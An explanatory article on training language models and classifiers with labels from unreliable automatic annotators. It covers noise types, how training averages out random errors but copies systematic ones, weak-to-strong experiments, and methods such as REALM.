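# Training a language model on labels from an unreliable automatic annotator

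## Automatic annotators, their labels and their errors

Language models and text classifiers learn from examples, many of them labelled, such as a film review marked "positive", an X-ray report marked "no fracture", or a web page scored 2 out of 3 for educational value. People used to write most of these labels by hand, but programs now write a large share of them. An *automatic annotator* is any program that assigns labels without a person checking each one, such as a list of keywords, a small classifier or a large language model. The model that learns from its labels is the *student*.

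Automatic annotators are cheap, but they make mistakes. The *true label* of an example is the label a careful expert would give it. The *noisy label* is the one the annotator gave, whether or not the two agree. A student model trained on noisy labels copies some of the annotator's mistakes but not others, so it can end up more accurate than the annotator. Which mistakes it copies depends largely on whether they follow a pattern that a model can learn.

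### Origins and spread

Training on automatic labels predates large language models. In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier to extract facts from sentences, such as which country a city is in. Hand-labelled collections at the time held about 17,000 examples, so they used Freebase, a public database of facts, as the annotator. Whenever a Wikipedia sentence mentioned both members of a pair that Freebase listed as related, they counted it as an example of that relation. With 1.8 million pairs to match, this method, called *distant supervision*, produced more training data than hand labelling could. It also produced bad examples. A sentence about how the Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France would be labelled as an example of France containing Nantes, though it doesn't say where Nantes is. Mintz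 and colleagues traced the idea to 1999 work in bioinformatics and a 2005 project that took its labels from the lexical database WordNet.

In *Data Programming*, Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) turned such tricks into a general method. The user writes several *labelling functions*, small programs that each test for one sign of the answer. A labelling function returns a label for some inputs and *abstains*, returning nothing, on the rest. Its *coverage* is the share of inputs on which it returns a label, and its accuracy is the share of those labels that are right. On 1,000 inputs, a function with 40% coverage and 85% accuracy, both within the range that Ratner and colleagues considered typical of their users' functions, gives 340 right labels, 60 wrong ones and 600 abstentions.

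*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), which describes software for this method, gives an example of a labeling function for medical papers. The function searches for the word "causes" between the name of a chemical and the name of a disease. It returns True if the chemical comes first, returns False if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word is absent. Different functions can give the same example different labels, so a vote or a statistical model has to merge their outputs into one label per example. *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gathers 22 datasets of this kind, with 3 to 164 functions each.

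Language models have since taken over many of these jobs. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers on annotation in computational social science and found that 85 recommend language models for it, at least under some conditions. Of those 85, 48 disregarded validation. Language models are also increasingly used to grade machine-written text. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation and found that the share using a language model as judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, overtaking human evaluation at 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the model judge against people. Models can also annotate in large volumes. *propella-1* (2026), a family of small annotating models, came with more than three billion document annotations.

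### Three annotators at work

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, labelled 224,316 chest X-rays by running a rule-based program over the radiologists' written reports. The program searches the summary of each report for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, covering 14 observations such as fracture and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). It then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, because a mention can be negated, as in "no evidence of pneumothorax". "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" expresses uncertainty, but a rule that treats "exclude" as a negation would mark it negative. The program therefore checks for uncertain phrases such as "cannot exclude" first, then for negations, then for other uncertain phrases. It labels a mention positive if no rule matches.

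The last step merges all mentions of an observation into one label for the report. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. If the report never mentions the observation, the label stays blank. Other rule sets must also define where a negation ends. *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* gives the example "No signs of infection, but pneumonia persists", in which the negation must end at "but".

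A small trained classifier replaces the hand-written rules with learned ones. For *Gaperon* (2025), a suite of English and French language models, the developers had a language model rate 500,000 documents as low, medium or high in quality. They trained XLM-R base, a compact multilingual model, on those ratings and ran it over web collections far too large for the bigger model to label at reasonable cost. Any pattern of error the classifier learned from the ratings carried over into its own labels. The quality that such classifiers measure is also rather vague. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) applies ten classifiers, six of them for quality, to some three million web documents. It defines a document's quality as its usefulness for training as *predicted* by a classifier, which is only a stand-in for how well the resulting model performs.

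A prompted language model labels text by following written instructions, which take the place of rules or training examples. *CuraWeb* (2026) prompts a model to act as a training-data annotator and score text from 0 to 3 on nine dimensions, including coherence, educational value and safety. For writing quality, a text scores 0 if serious errors dominate it and 3 if it has none. Labels can also be decided by a vote among several models. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reports that Horych (2025) produced 48,330 media bias labels by majority vote of three language models.

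### Where a label enters training

Training a language model usually has two phases. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from a large general corpus and gains most of its knowledge of language. *Fine-tuning* then trains it more briefly on a particular task or kind of text. Noisy labels can enter either phase, in one of three roles.

The label may be the *target* that the student learns to predict. The training loss is then usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to the noisy label. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the student towards the noisy label whether or not the label is correct.

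The label may instead be a *tag* inside the text, such as a line reading "quality: low" above a document. The student learns what text tends to follow each tag, and a user who wants good text can then supply the high-quality tag. A wrong tag teaches the student to associate a document with the wrong quality level, but it doesn't change the document's text.

Finally, the label may serve as a *reward*. The student writes an answer, the annotator scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the student produces the texts to be scored, an annotator that is reliable on ordinary text may have to score answers quite unlike it.

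Developers also use labels just to filter training data. *Gaperon*, for example, discarded web pages with poor ratings. Labels used this way affect which text the model trains on, but the model doesn't train on the labels themselves.

### What an error depends on

The *noise rate* of a dataset is the share of examples whose noisy label differs from the true label. When a class is rare, an annotator can have a low noise rate and still be useless. Hedderich, Zhu and Klakow (2021), in *Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data*, released about 217,000 words of labelled Estonian text, of which some 20,000 belong to names of people, places or organisations. An annotator that marked every word "not a name" would have a noise rate of about 9% on this text but would find none of the names. For rare classes researchers therefore report *precision*, the share of the labels for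 a class that are right, and *recall*, the share of the class's true members that the annotator finds.

The noise rate also doesn't specify what the errors depend on. In the simplest case they depend on nothing, so every label has the same chance ε of being wrong, and with k classes each of the wrong labels has probability ε/(k − 1). With ε = 0.3 and four classes, each wrong label has probability 0.1. This is the purest form of *random error*, because nothing in the input predicts it. Experimenters create it by flipping correct labels with a random number generator, but real annotators' errors are seldom spread so evenly.

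When errors depend on the true class, a *noise matrix* describes the annotator. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that an example of true class i receives the label j. Suppose 90% of the examples belong to a class with a 5% error rate and the other 10% to a class with a 50% error rate. The overall noise rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5, or only 9.5%, even though the annotator mislabels half of the rarer class. Error rates also differed by class when Hedderich and Klakow (2018), in *Training a Neural Network in a Low-Resource Setting*, labelled English news text by looking up words in lists of names. This method found 65% of the places, 26% of the people and none of the miscellaneous names, a class it did not cover.

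Errors may depend on the input. The percentages for the name lists reflect how the lists handle particular words. A name missing from the lists goes unrecognised every time it occurs. "Tartu" is on two lists because it is both an Estonian city and a person's name. "Friday" may appear in a list of people until somebody adds an exception. These are *systematic errors*, which recur on inputs with some recognisable feature, so a model can learn to predict them. That shared feature is what matters for the student, since every error of a program without randomness depends on the input in the trivial sense that the same text always gets the same label. A noise matrix averages over inputs, so it doesn't show which features the errors depend on.

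Errors may also vary between runs, so that the same input gets different labels. This happens with language models that sample their answers with some randomness, and *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that small changes in a prompt can also shift the labels. Baumann and colleagues collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks to see how much such choices matter. By picking a model and one of a few paraphrased prompts, a researcher could make a non-existent effect look statistically significant in 94.4% of cases. But variation between prompts becomes random error in a dataset only if the prompt changes from text to text. If the same prompt is used for every text and its wording leads the model to mistake irony for abuse, the model repeats that mistake throughout the dataset, so the error is systematic.

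Two annotators with equal noise rates can therefore give a student model very different labels to learn from. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) simulated this by holding each annotator's accuracy fixed and varying only where the wrong answers fell. These were spread evenly over all wrong options, fell mostly on one neighbouring option, or always fell a fixed distance from the right one. They call the fixed shift "systematic", although it depends only on the annotator and the true class.

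### Hard cases

*CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a report in which the CheXpert program did not recognize "cannot be entirely excluded" as an expression of uncertainty. The program's rules cover "cannot exclude" but not this wording, so it labels the mention positive by default, where an expert would mark it uncertain. The error is systematic because the same gap in the rules affects any report that words its doubt this way. Every affected report belongs to the class "uncertain", but the error depends on the wording rather than the class, since the program labels many other uncertain reports correctly. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) describes a broader gap of the same type, in which such rules catch explicit markers like "possibly" but often miss doubt that a radiologist conveys without one.

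If the program had left the phrase unlabeled, the noise rate would not have risen, because a missing label doesn't count as an error. Assigning a default label instead of abstaining can cause errors. For example, the name lists of Hedderich and Klakow assign "not a name" to every word they don't match, so any name missing from the lists is labeled wrongly.

Ties are less clear-cut, because breaking them at random produces random errors at a rate that varies with the input. If one labelling function returns True for a sentence and another returns False, an unweighted majority vote yields no label, as Ratner and colleagues note in *Snorkel*. If the software tosses a coin instead, about half of the tied sentences get the wrong label. Only certain wordings trigger both functions, so a student could learn where the labels are unreliable, but it couldn't predict which label a tied sentence received.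 This is still true if the software tosses the coin once and stores the result, because the stored label is no easier to predict from the text.

Expert disagreement is a bigger problem for the definitions, because "the label a careful expert would give" assumes that experts would give the same one. Smit and colleagues scored one radiologist's labels against another's and found an F1 of 0.805 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had people and language models extract details from research papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, the human annotators reached 0.585 with one another, and the best model reached 0.606 against the labels they had settled by discussion.

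When experts disagree about a label, one remedy is to fix a procedure, such as a consensus discussion or a majority vote, and call its outcome the true label. Another is to accept that the input has a range of defensible labels. *Learning from Weak Labelers as Constraints* (Agrawal, Pukdee and colleagues, 2025) defines an annotator's error both against the most probable label and against a label drawn at random from that range, in proportion to its probability. Suppose seven in ten radiologists would diagnose pneumonia from a report. An annotator that answers "pneumonia" makes no error under the first definition, but under the second it is wrong 30% of the time, which is the lowest rate any annotator could achieve. A noise rate on contested inputs is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with the definition used.

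### The weak-to-strong experiment

To test whether a student can surpass its annotator, researchers need true labels that they can withhold from the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) designed such a test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to simulate a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they put a small model in the people's place.

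Burns and colleagues fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels and use it to label a fresh set of examples. They then fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on those noisy labels. They also fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels, which gives a ceiling for what the student could have achieved. The errors in the noisy labels come from the small model's weaknesses, so they depend on the input, and Burns and colleagues consider them much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

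The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, expresses the result as a single number:

PGR = (student − annotator) / (ceiling − annotator)

If the annotator scores 60%, the student 72% and the model trained on true labels 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. The student has closed 60% of the gap between its annotator's score and the score it would have reached with true labels. A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with noisy labels as it would have with true ones, and a negative PGR means that it did worse than its annotator. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, points out that a student that imitated its annotator perfectly, including its errors, would have a PGR of 0.

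PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't measure the size of the gap. An annotator at 78%, a student at 79.2% and a ceiling of 80% also give a PGR of 0.6, though the student gains only 1.2 points. If the annotator already matches the ceiling, there is no gap to recover. EleutherAI left out four of its 25 datasets because all the models had near-perfect scores on them.

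## How training averages out random errors

Suppose an annotator sorts film reviews into positive and negative and mislabels one in five at random. A model trained on its labels can still learn to classify every review correctly, because among similar reviews the right label appears four times as often as the wrong one. Training with the usual loss moves the model's predicted probabilities toward these frequencies, so its most probable answer is the right one.

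### What cross-entropy fits

Researchers call this loss, the negative log-probability of the noisy label, *cross-entropy*. Take a large group of positive reviews, 80% of them labelled "positive" and 20% "negative", with nothing in the text to predict which ones the annotator got wrong. If the student gives "positive" the probability p throughout the group, its average loss is

L(p) = −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

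The slope of this curve is −0.8/p + 0.2/(1 − p), which equals zero only at p = 0.8. The average loss there is 0.50. At p = 0.99 it would be 0.93, because the loss would fall slightly on each right label but rise to 4.6 on each wrong one. With any number of classes, the average loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the frequencies of the noisy labels for that kind of input.

The ideal student's probabilities therefore reproduce the annotator's error rate, and its accuracy depends on how the user turns those probabilities into answers. Taking the most likely label gives "positive" every time, which is correct, while sampling from the probabilities gives a wrong answer one time in five, which is no better than the annotator.

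*Temperature* covers the range between these two. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04 before rescaling, so the right answer's probability is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. At T = 0.25, it is about 0.996.

A student of this kind is also less confident than it should be, since it gives a probability of 0.8 to answers that are always right. Khan and Misri (2026) saw this in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They fine-tuned a model of about 395 million parameters, which picks one of several named options, on 2,818 examples written and labelled by a language model. The model was over-confident when trained on the original labels. When they replaced some of the labels with wrong ones, its average confidence fell below its accuracy in every run.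 Part of the shift may come from a later step in their training program, which uses a slice of the same noisy data to adjust the model's confidence.

All this applies to a student that has seen enough examples and learned only what they have in common. A large network can also memorise individual wrong labels if it trains for long enough.

### When the top choice survives

The model's top choice stays correct as long as the true label is more frequent than any single wrong label. With K classes and a noise rate r spread evenly over the wrong labels, the true label has frequency 1 − r and each wrong one has r/(K − 1). The true label is therefore the most frequent when r is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes, 75% for four and 90% for ten. With four classes and 60% noise, most labels are wrong, but the true label still appears 40% of the time and each wrong label 20%.

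If all the errors of a class go to one other class, the wrong label becomes more common than the true one once its frequency r passes one half, however many classes there are. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) derive both limits from the general rule that errors spread evenly over s wrong classes give a limit of s/(s + 1). They tested the rule on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using training methods designed for noisy labels. With CleanLab, one of these methods, accuracy fell from 83% to 22% as the noise rate rose from 40% to 60% and all errors of a class went to one other class. When the errors were spread over five classes, where the limit is 83%, the same rise in noise lowered accuracy by only five percentage points.

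Language models behave similarly. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5 models on multiple-choice questions with simulated errors spread evenly over the wrong options. Averaged across the simulated annotators, the noise rates were about 37%, 50% and 63%. The table shows the accuracy of their largest model (780 million parameters) after ordinary training on PIQA, which has two options per question, and OpenBookQA, which has four.

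| Noise rate | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8% | 71.6% |
| 37% | 75.1% | 68.8% |
| 50% | 52.0% | 65.7% |
| 63% | 26.3% | 61.4% |

With two options, the model still performs well when 37% of the labels are wrong, but it drops to chance at 50%. Above that, it learns the wrong answers and does far worse than guessing. With four options, it doesn't drop to chance until 75% of the labels are wrong, and at 63% it is still within about ten points of its score when trained on true labels.

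These limits assume that the input determines the true label. When it doesn't, uneven noise can change the most likely label at a much lower error rate. Suppose 55% of careful experts would call a certain kind of comment abusive, and the annotator marks 20% of abusive comments as harmless but never makes the opposite mistake. The noisy label is then "abusive" in only 0.55 × 0.8, or 44%, of cases, so "harmless" becomes the most likely label. If both kinds of comment had a 20% error rate, "abusive" would remain the most likely label, at 53%. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove that only evenly spread errors preserve the most likely label whatever the true probabilities are.

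### The rate that counts is local

The noise rate in these limits is the rate among similar inputs, which can be much higher or lower than the average over the dataset. If an annotator mislabels 80% of the sarcastic reviews, which make up a tenth of the data, and labels the rest correctly, the dataset's noise rate is only 8%, but a student that can recognise sarcasm will get the sarcastic reviews wrong. If the annotator instead errs at random on 40% of all reviews, the student's top choice can still be right on every one.

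Oyen and colleagues showed the first effect on artificial data with up to ten classes. When they concentrated the errors on the examples furthest from the true boundary between classes, a small neural network lost significant accuracy at noise rates of 10% and 20%, far below the limits for evenly spread errors.

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite in a version of CIFAR-10 labeled by human workers, where 40% of the labels are wrong. They trained one simple classifier on the true labels and another on the noisy ones, both using features from a pretrained image model, and compared their predictions. They estimate that the most frequent noisy label differs from the true one on at most 4% of images, so the workers' wrong answers rarely outnumbered the right ones for any one kind of picture.

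Rule-based annotators can do worse. Hedderich and colleagues matched seven increasingly refined versions of their word lists against Estonian text, and the resulting labels recovered between 18% and 49% of the names. In every version, therefore, most names had a wrong label, usually "not a name". The overall noise rate doesn't show this, because names are rare. Training the student on more text labelled by the same lists would only make it more confident in the wrong labels.

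### The cost in data

Below the limit, random errors slow learning. With two classes and a noise rate r, the true label has an expected lead of n(1 − 2r) over the wrong one among n similar examples. Chance moves this lead up or down by an amount that grows with the square root of n. At 40% noise, 25 labels give an expected lead of five, and the typical fluctuation is also about five, so the wrong label will often be ahead. With 100 labels, the expected lead is 20 and the fluctuation only about 10. As r rises, n has to grow roughly as 1/(1 − 2r)² to keep the ratio of lead to fluctuation the same.

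Under this formula, training on labels with 10% noise requires 1.6 times as many examples as training on clean labels. The multiple rises to 2.8 at 20% noise, 6.3 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

The factor 1 − 2r also appears in general learning theory. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, surveys a line of results that starts with Angluin and Laird in 1988. Random flips preserve the ranking of candidate classifiers but shrink the differences between their measured error rates. If labels are flipped at rate r, a classifier with true error e disagrees with them at a rate of r + (1 − 2r)e. At 20% noise, classifiers with true errors of 5% and 10% disagree with the labels 23% and 26% of the time. The gap has shrunk from five points to three, so it takes more examples to detect. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) uses the same factor to convert the size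 of a noisy dataset into an equivalent number of clean examples: D noisy examples are worth D(1 − 2r)² clean ones, so a million labels with 20% random flips are worth about 360,000 clean labels.

Noise does less harm when there are more classes. With K classes and a noise rate of r, the true label's lead over each rival is 1 − rK/(K − 1), which at 40% noise is 0.2 for two classes and 0.47 for four. Pretraining also helps, since the student doesn't have to learn everything from the labels. In Khan and Misri's experiments, where most questions had three or more options, the model scored 69.4% before fine-tuning and 86.9% after fine-tuning with all the original labels. Randomly replacing 10% of the labels had no detectable effect, while replacing 20% lowered the score by 3.4 points and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7. Khan and Misri also trained on smaller sets with the original labels. Compared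 with those runs, the 2,818 examples at 40% noise did about as well as 480 with the original labels would have. That is 17% of the total, whereas the two-class formula would give 4%. These are single runs, and a different random seed could shift such estimates noticeably.

Buying several labels for each example and taking a vote doesn't help either. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares this with spending the same budget on single labels for more examples. It finds that the total number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2r)² with the error rate r in both cases, and that voting needs slightly more labels. Voting also requires the labels' errors to be independent, so running the same keyword program again adds nothing.

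### Learning from many sources at once

A dataset often mixes labels from several sources. If the input doesn't show which source gave each label, training with cross-entropy fits the student to the average of the sources' answers, and its top choice becomes a kind of vote among them. This happens even when no example has more than one label, provided the student makes similar predictions for similar inputs.

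Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess, using human players in place of annotators and their moves in place of labels. They trained small language models, each with 50 million parameters, to continue written records of games from Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. They did not give the models the board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then rated the models through 300 games each against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and varied the temperature from 0.001 to 1.5. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

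At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the top choice, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At higher temperatures this advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts. If three players find the best move in a position 50%, 40% and 30% of the time, a model that samples from the average of their moves finds it 40% of the time, which is worse than the best player. But if their mistakes are scattered over many other moves, the best move is the most frequent, and a model that takes the top choice plays it every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at temperature 1 cannot beat the best source if each source is equally likely to answer each input.

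Compared with temperature 1, the lowest temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It also raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Most of the benefit came from a minority of positions, and in some the gain was more than five points. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

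The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better players' errors vary less, so a vote corrects less. In positions common enough to measure, the moves of the players up to 1500 were less varied than those of the weaker groups. But three models are too few to establish this. The two successful ones also both stopped near 1500, so a model of this size may be unable to play much better than that without being given the board position.

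Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, separate this averaging, which they call *skill denoising*, from two other ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented a world of fictional people and places, so the student couldn't have learned about it in pretraining, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts. In the denoising experiment, an expert who didn't know a fact replaced part of it with a random entity of the same type, such as one country with another. GPT-2, trained on text from 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. Although four in five statements were false, the false ones contradicted one another, so the true answer was usually the most common.

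The second way, *skill selection*, can work even when non-experts share a misconception and a majority vote would choose it. It requires sources to write more often about what they know. With enough experts who wrote mainly about their own fields, the student came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Labelling functions meet the same requirement when they abstain on inputs they can't label reliably, but not when they assign a default label to everything they don't recognise.

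The third, *skill generalisation*, means combining facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. It was much harder. A model with a billion parameters scored 34% on such questions, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. When it could write out the intermediate step, it scored above 60%.

### What disagreement reveals

When several annotators label the same examples, the developer can combine their labels before training. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time on a two-class task and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. A majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such annotators, it would be right 83.7% of the time.

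The gain from voting depends on the annotators making errors independently. If two of the three are copies of each other, they outvote the third whenever it disagrees, so the vote is right only as often as they are, 70% of the time. Two programs built on the same word list are nearly copies. A vote can also be less accurate than its best annotator. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and the other two guess, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

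It would be better to weight the annotators by accuracy, and their disagreements make it possible to estimate this without any true labels. Let an annotator with accuracy a have the score s = 2a − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If annotators i and j err independently and equally often on both classes, they agree on a share (1 + sᵢsⱼ)/2 of the examples. Each agreement rate thus gives the product of two scores, and three annotators give three products, which are enough to solve for the three scores:

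s₁² = (s₁s₂)(s₁s₃) / (s₂s₃)

For example, annotators with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60% have scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The first two agree on 66% of examples, the first and third on 58%, and the last two on 54%. These agreement rates give products of 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, so s₁² is 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, which recovers the first annotator's accuracy of 90%. The equations would fit equally well if each annotator were as far below chance as it is above it, so the method has to assume that the annotators are mostly better than chance.

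This calculation can be badly wrong when annotators share errors, because their agreement on wrong labels raises their estimated accuracy. Suppose the second and third annotators have the same accuracies as before but make many of the same mistakes, so that they agree on 70% of examples instead of 54%. The estimate for the first annotator drops from 90% to 68%, and the estimate for the second rises from 70% to 95%.

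### Learning each annotator's reliability during training

A classic version of this idea, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates the annotators' error rates first and then produces one label per example for training. *REALM* (2026) estimates them while the student trains. Ghiasvand and colleagues give each annotator i a reliability βᵢ between 0 and 1, and model the probability of its label y as

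βᵢ × (the student's probability for y) + (1 − βᵢ)/K

One method models each label as a mixture of the student's own answer and a blind guess among K options, where the annotator's reliability, β, is the weight on the student's answer. Training adjusts the student and the reliabilities together, and needs only the labels and the identity of the annotator who gave each one. Suppose the student gives a label a probability of 0.01 on a question with four options. Ordinary cross-entropy would give a loss of 4.6 and push the student hard towards that label. If the label comes from an annotator with β = 0.1, the mixture gives it a probability of 0.226 and the loss is only 1.5. Nearly all of that probability comes from the guessing term, so the label hardly changes the student. Because the method estimates reliability for each annotator, it also works when each example has a single label and voting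 is impossible.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on five multiple-choice benchmarks with three simulated annotators. It beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 configurations, by five points on average. In the hardest case, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. With errors spread evenly, the largest model averaged 64.4% across the benchmarks, compared with 47.1% for ordinary training and 70.7% for training on true labels.

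Ghiasvand and colleagues also used labels from real crowd workers. On Wikipedia comments that may contain a personal attack, with one label per comment, the 250-million-parameter model scored 92.4% with *REALM* and 84.7% with ordinary training. With every worker's label for each comment, it reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid and Skene's method and 84.9% for a majority vote. On comments rated for toxicity, the majority vote scored 66.6%, below the 70.8% from ordinary training on all the separate labels. These results somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers built each pool from the workers who agreed most and least with the true labels. On a dataset labelled for emotion by trained raters of similar quality, *REALM* made practically no difference.

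The method is weakest with two classes. In the hardest case on PIQA, it gave the annotator that was 90% accurate an estimated reliability of only 0.28, although it gave the two bad annotators zero and the largest model still scored 76.5%. The two bad annotators mostly agree with each other in that case and supply two thirds of the labels, so the labels alone favour the wrong answers. The student presumably overcomes this by using its pretrained knowledge, provided the reliabilities adjust before training on the labels overwrites it. Consistent with this, the 250-million-parameter model scored 65.7% when the reliabilities were learned quickly and 40.9% when they were learned slowly.

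Ghiasvand and colleagues used human and simulated annotators and fairly small models, so the size of the gain for a pool of labelling programs or large language models is still unknown. *REALM* also assigns each annotator one reliability for all inputs. A program that is right on 95% of texts but always wrong on sarcasm would get a high reliability, and training would treat its labels on sarcasm as reliable too.

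## How training reproduces systematic errors

The training loss depends only on the noisy labels, so training teaches the model to reproduce both correct labels and errors that follow a rule, even if an expert would reject that rule.

Suppose half of a set of film reviews are positive, and a fifth of the positive ones praise the film with a double negative, such as "not a bad film at all". A keyword program finds the word "bad" and labels all of these reviews negative but labels every other review correctly. These reviews make up 10% of the set, so the program is 90% accurate. A second annotator is also 90% accurate but makes its errors at random.

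With the second annotator, the errors average out, so the student's top choice is right on every review, at an average loss of about 0.33. With the keyword program, training pushes the student to label the double negatives wrongly, because only then can the loss fall almost to zero. A student that gave the true label a probability of 0.99 on every review would have a loss of 4.6 on each double negative and an average loss of 0.47.

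Testing on held-out reviews doesn't reveal the problem if the keyword program labelled those too, because the student that copies the program scores 100% and a student that is always right scores 90%.

The outcome also depends on which distinctions the student can make. If a student recognises praise but can't distinguish double negatives from other praise, it can't predict which one in five positive reviews has the wrong label. Because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, its top choice is still right for every review.

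### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues compared predictable and random errors directly in 2023. They ran SciQ, a set of science questions with proposed answers, through a pretrained model and kept the numbers it computed for each question, called features. Their annotators were simple linear classifiers that learned from 10,000 questions with true labels, using only the first *k* features. The students were also linear classifiers, but they used all the features and learned from the annotators' labels for the other 13,000 questions. A student could therefore reproduce any annotator exactly by ignoring the extra features.

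The students barely improved on their annotators. The students agreed with the annotators far more often than the annotators were right, so they had learned many of the annotators' errors. Agreement was still below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

Burns and colleagues then took the true labels and flipped some at random to match each annotator's accuracy exactly. Students trained on these labels were clearly more accurate than the labels. In a third test, they took the labels of the annotator with 300 features and flipped some of those at random. The student ended up about as accurate as the labels had been before the flips, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

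This is a clean demonstration, but an artificial one, since a language model can't usually reproduce its annotator exactly. Burns and colleagues also made six sets of labels for each of several language tasks, all with the same error rate. One set came from a real small model. For the others, they flipped the true labels of

- random examples
- the longest texts
- the shortest texts
- the examples on which a large model trained on true labels was least sure
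- the examples on which that model was most confidently right.

Burns and colleagues report that the students' gains over the labels "vary wildly" between the sets. Students were generally more accurate when the errors were harder for them to imitate.

### How many errors students copy

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues trained large language models on labels from smaller ones and measured how often student and annotator gave the same answer. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the annotator's accuracy, which is only possible if the student copies some of the annotator's errors. If an annotator is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, both must give the same wrong answer at least 10% of the time. Since the annotator is wrong 30% of the time, the student has copied at least a third of its errors.

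Larger students, however, copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets, and Burns and colleagues did not stop training early in these runs. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models are hard for larger ones to fit, at least when fine-tuning data are limited. Adding a loss term that rewards confidence in the student's own predictions reduced the copying further. In a few cases, the student then agreed with the true labels more often than with its training labels.

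Later experiments with openly available models also found that students copy some of the annotator's errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion, using the added confidence term. The students correctly answered 71.9% of the test questions that the annotator got wrong but the larger model got right when trained on true labels. The tasks had two possible answers, so the students gave the annotator's wrong answer on the other 28%.

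### Errors that gather on one wrong answer

Some errors give examples of one class the same wrong label, whatever their phrasing. Khan and Misri tested such errors in November 2026 on the encoder they had fine-tuned with 2,818 model-written examples. For each answer option, they found the wrong option that models trained on the original labels considered most probable. They call the two a *confusable pair*. For instance, the category for login questions might be paired with the one for password questions. In one run, they replaced 20% of the labels with the other option in the pair, for comparison with runs in which the wrong labels were random.

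| Labels replaced | Accuracy lost (points) | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | +6.6 |
| 10%, random | 0.2 | −4.6 |
| 20%, random | 3.4 | −12.3 |
| 40%, random | 8.7 | −24.3 |
| 20%, confusable pair | 7.4 | −7.2 |

When 20% of labels were wrong, confusable-pair errors reduced accuracy more than twice as much as random errors did, and nearly as much as random errors at 40%. Based on the runs with the original labels, the 2,818 examples were as useful as about 1,098 clean ones (39% of the total) when 20% had random errors, but only 455 (16%) when 20% had confusable-pair errors.

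The true label was still about four times as common as its partner, so with enough data the model's top choice should be right under either kind of noise. But concentrated errors need more data to average out. In a question with twelve options, 20% random errors give each wrong option less than 2% of the labels, so the true label is ahead of each one by about 78 percentage points. When all the errors go to the partner, the true label is ahead of it by only 60.

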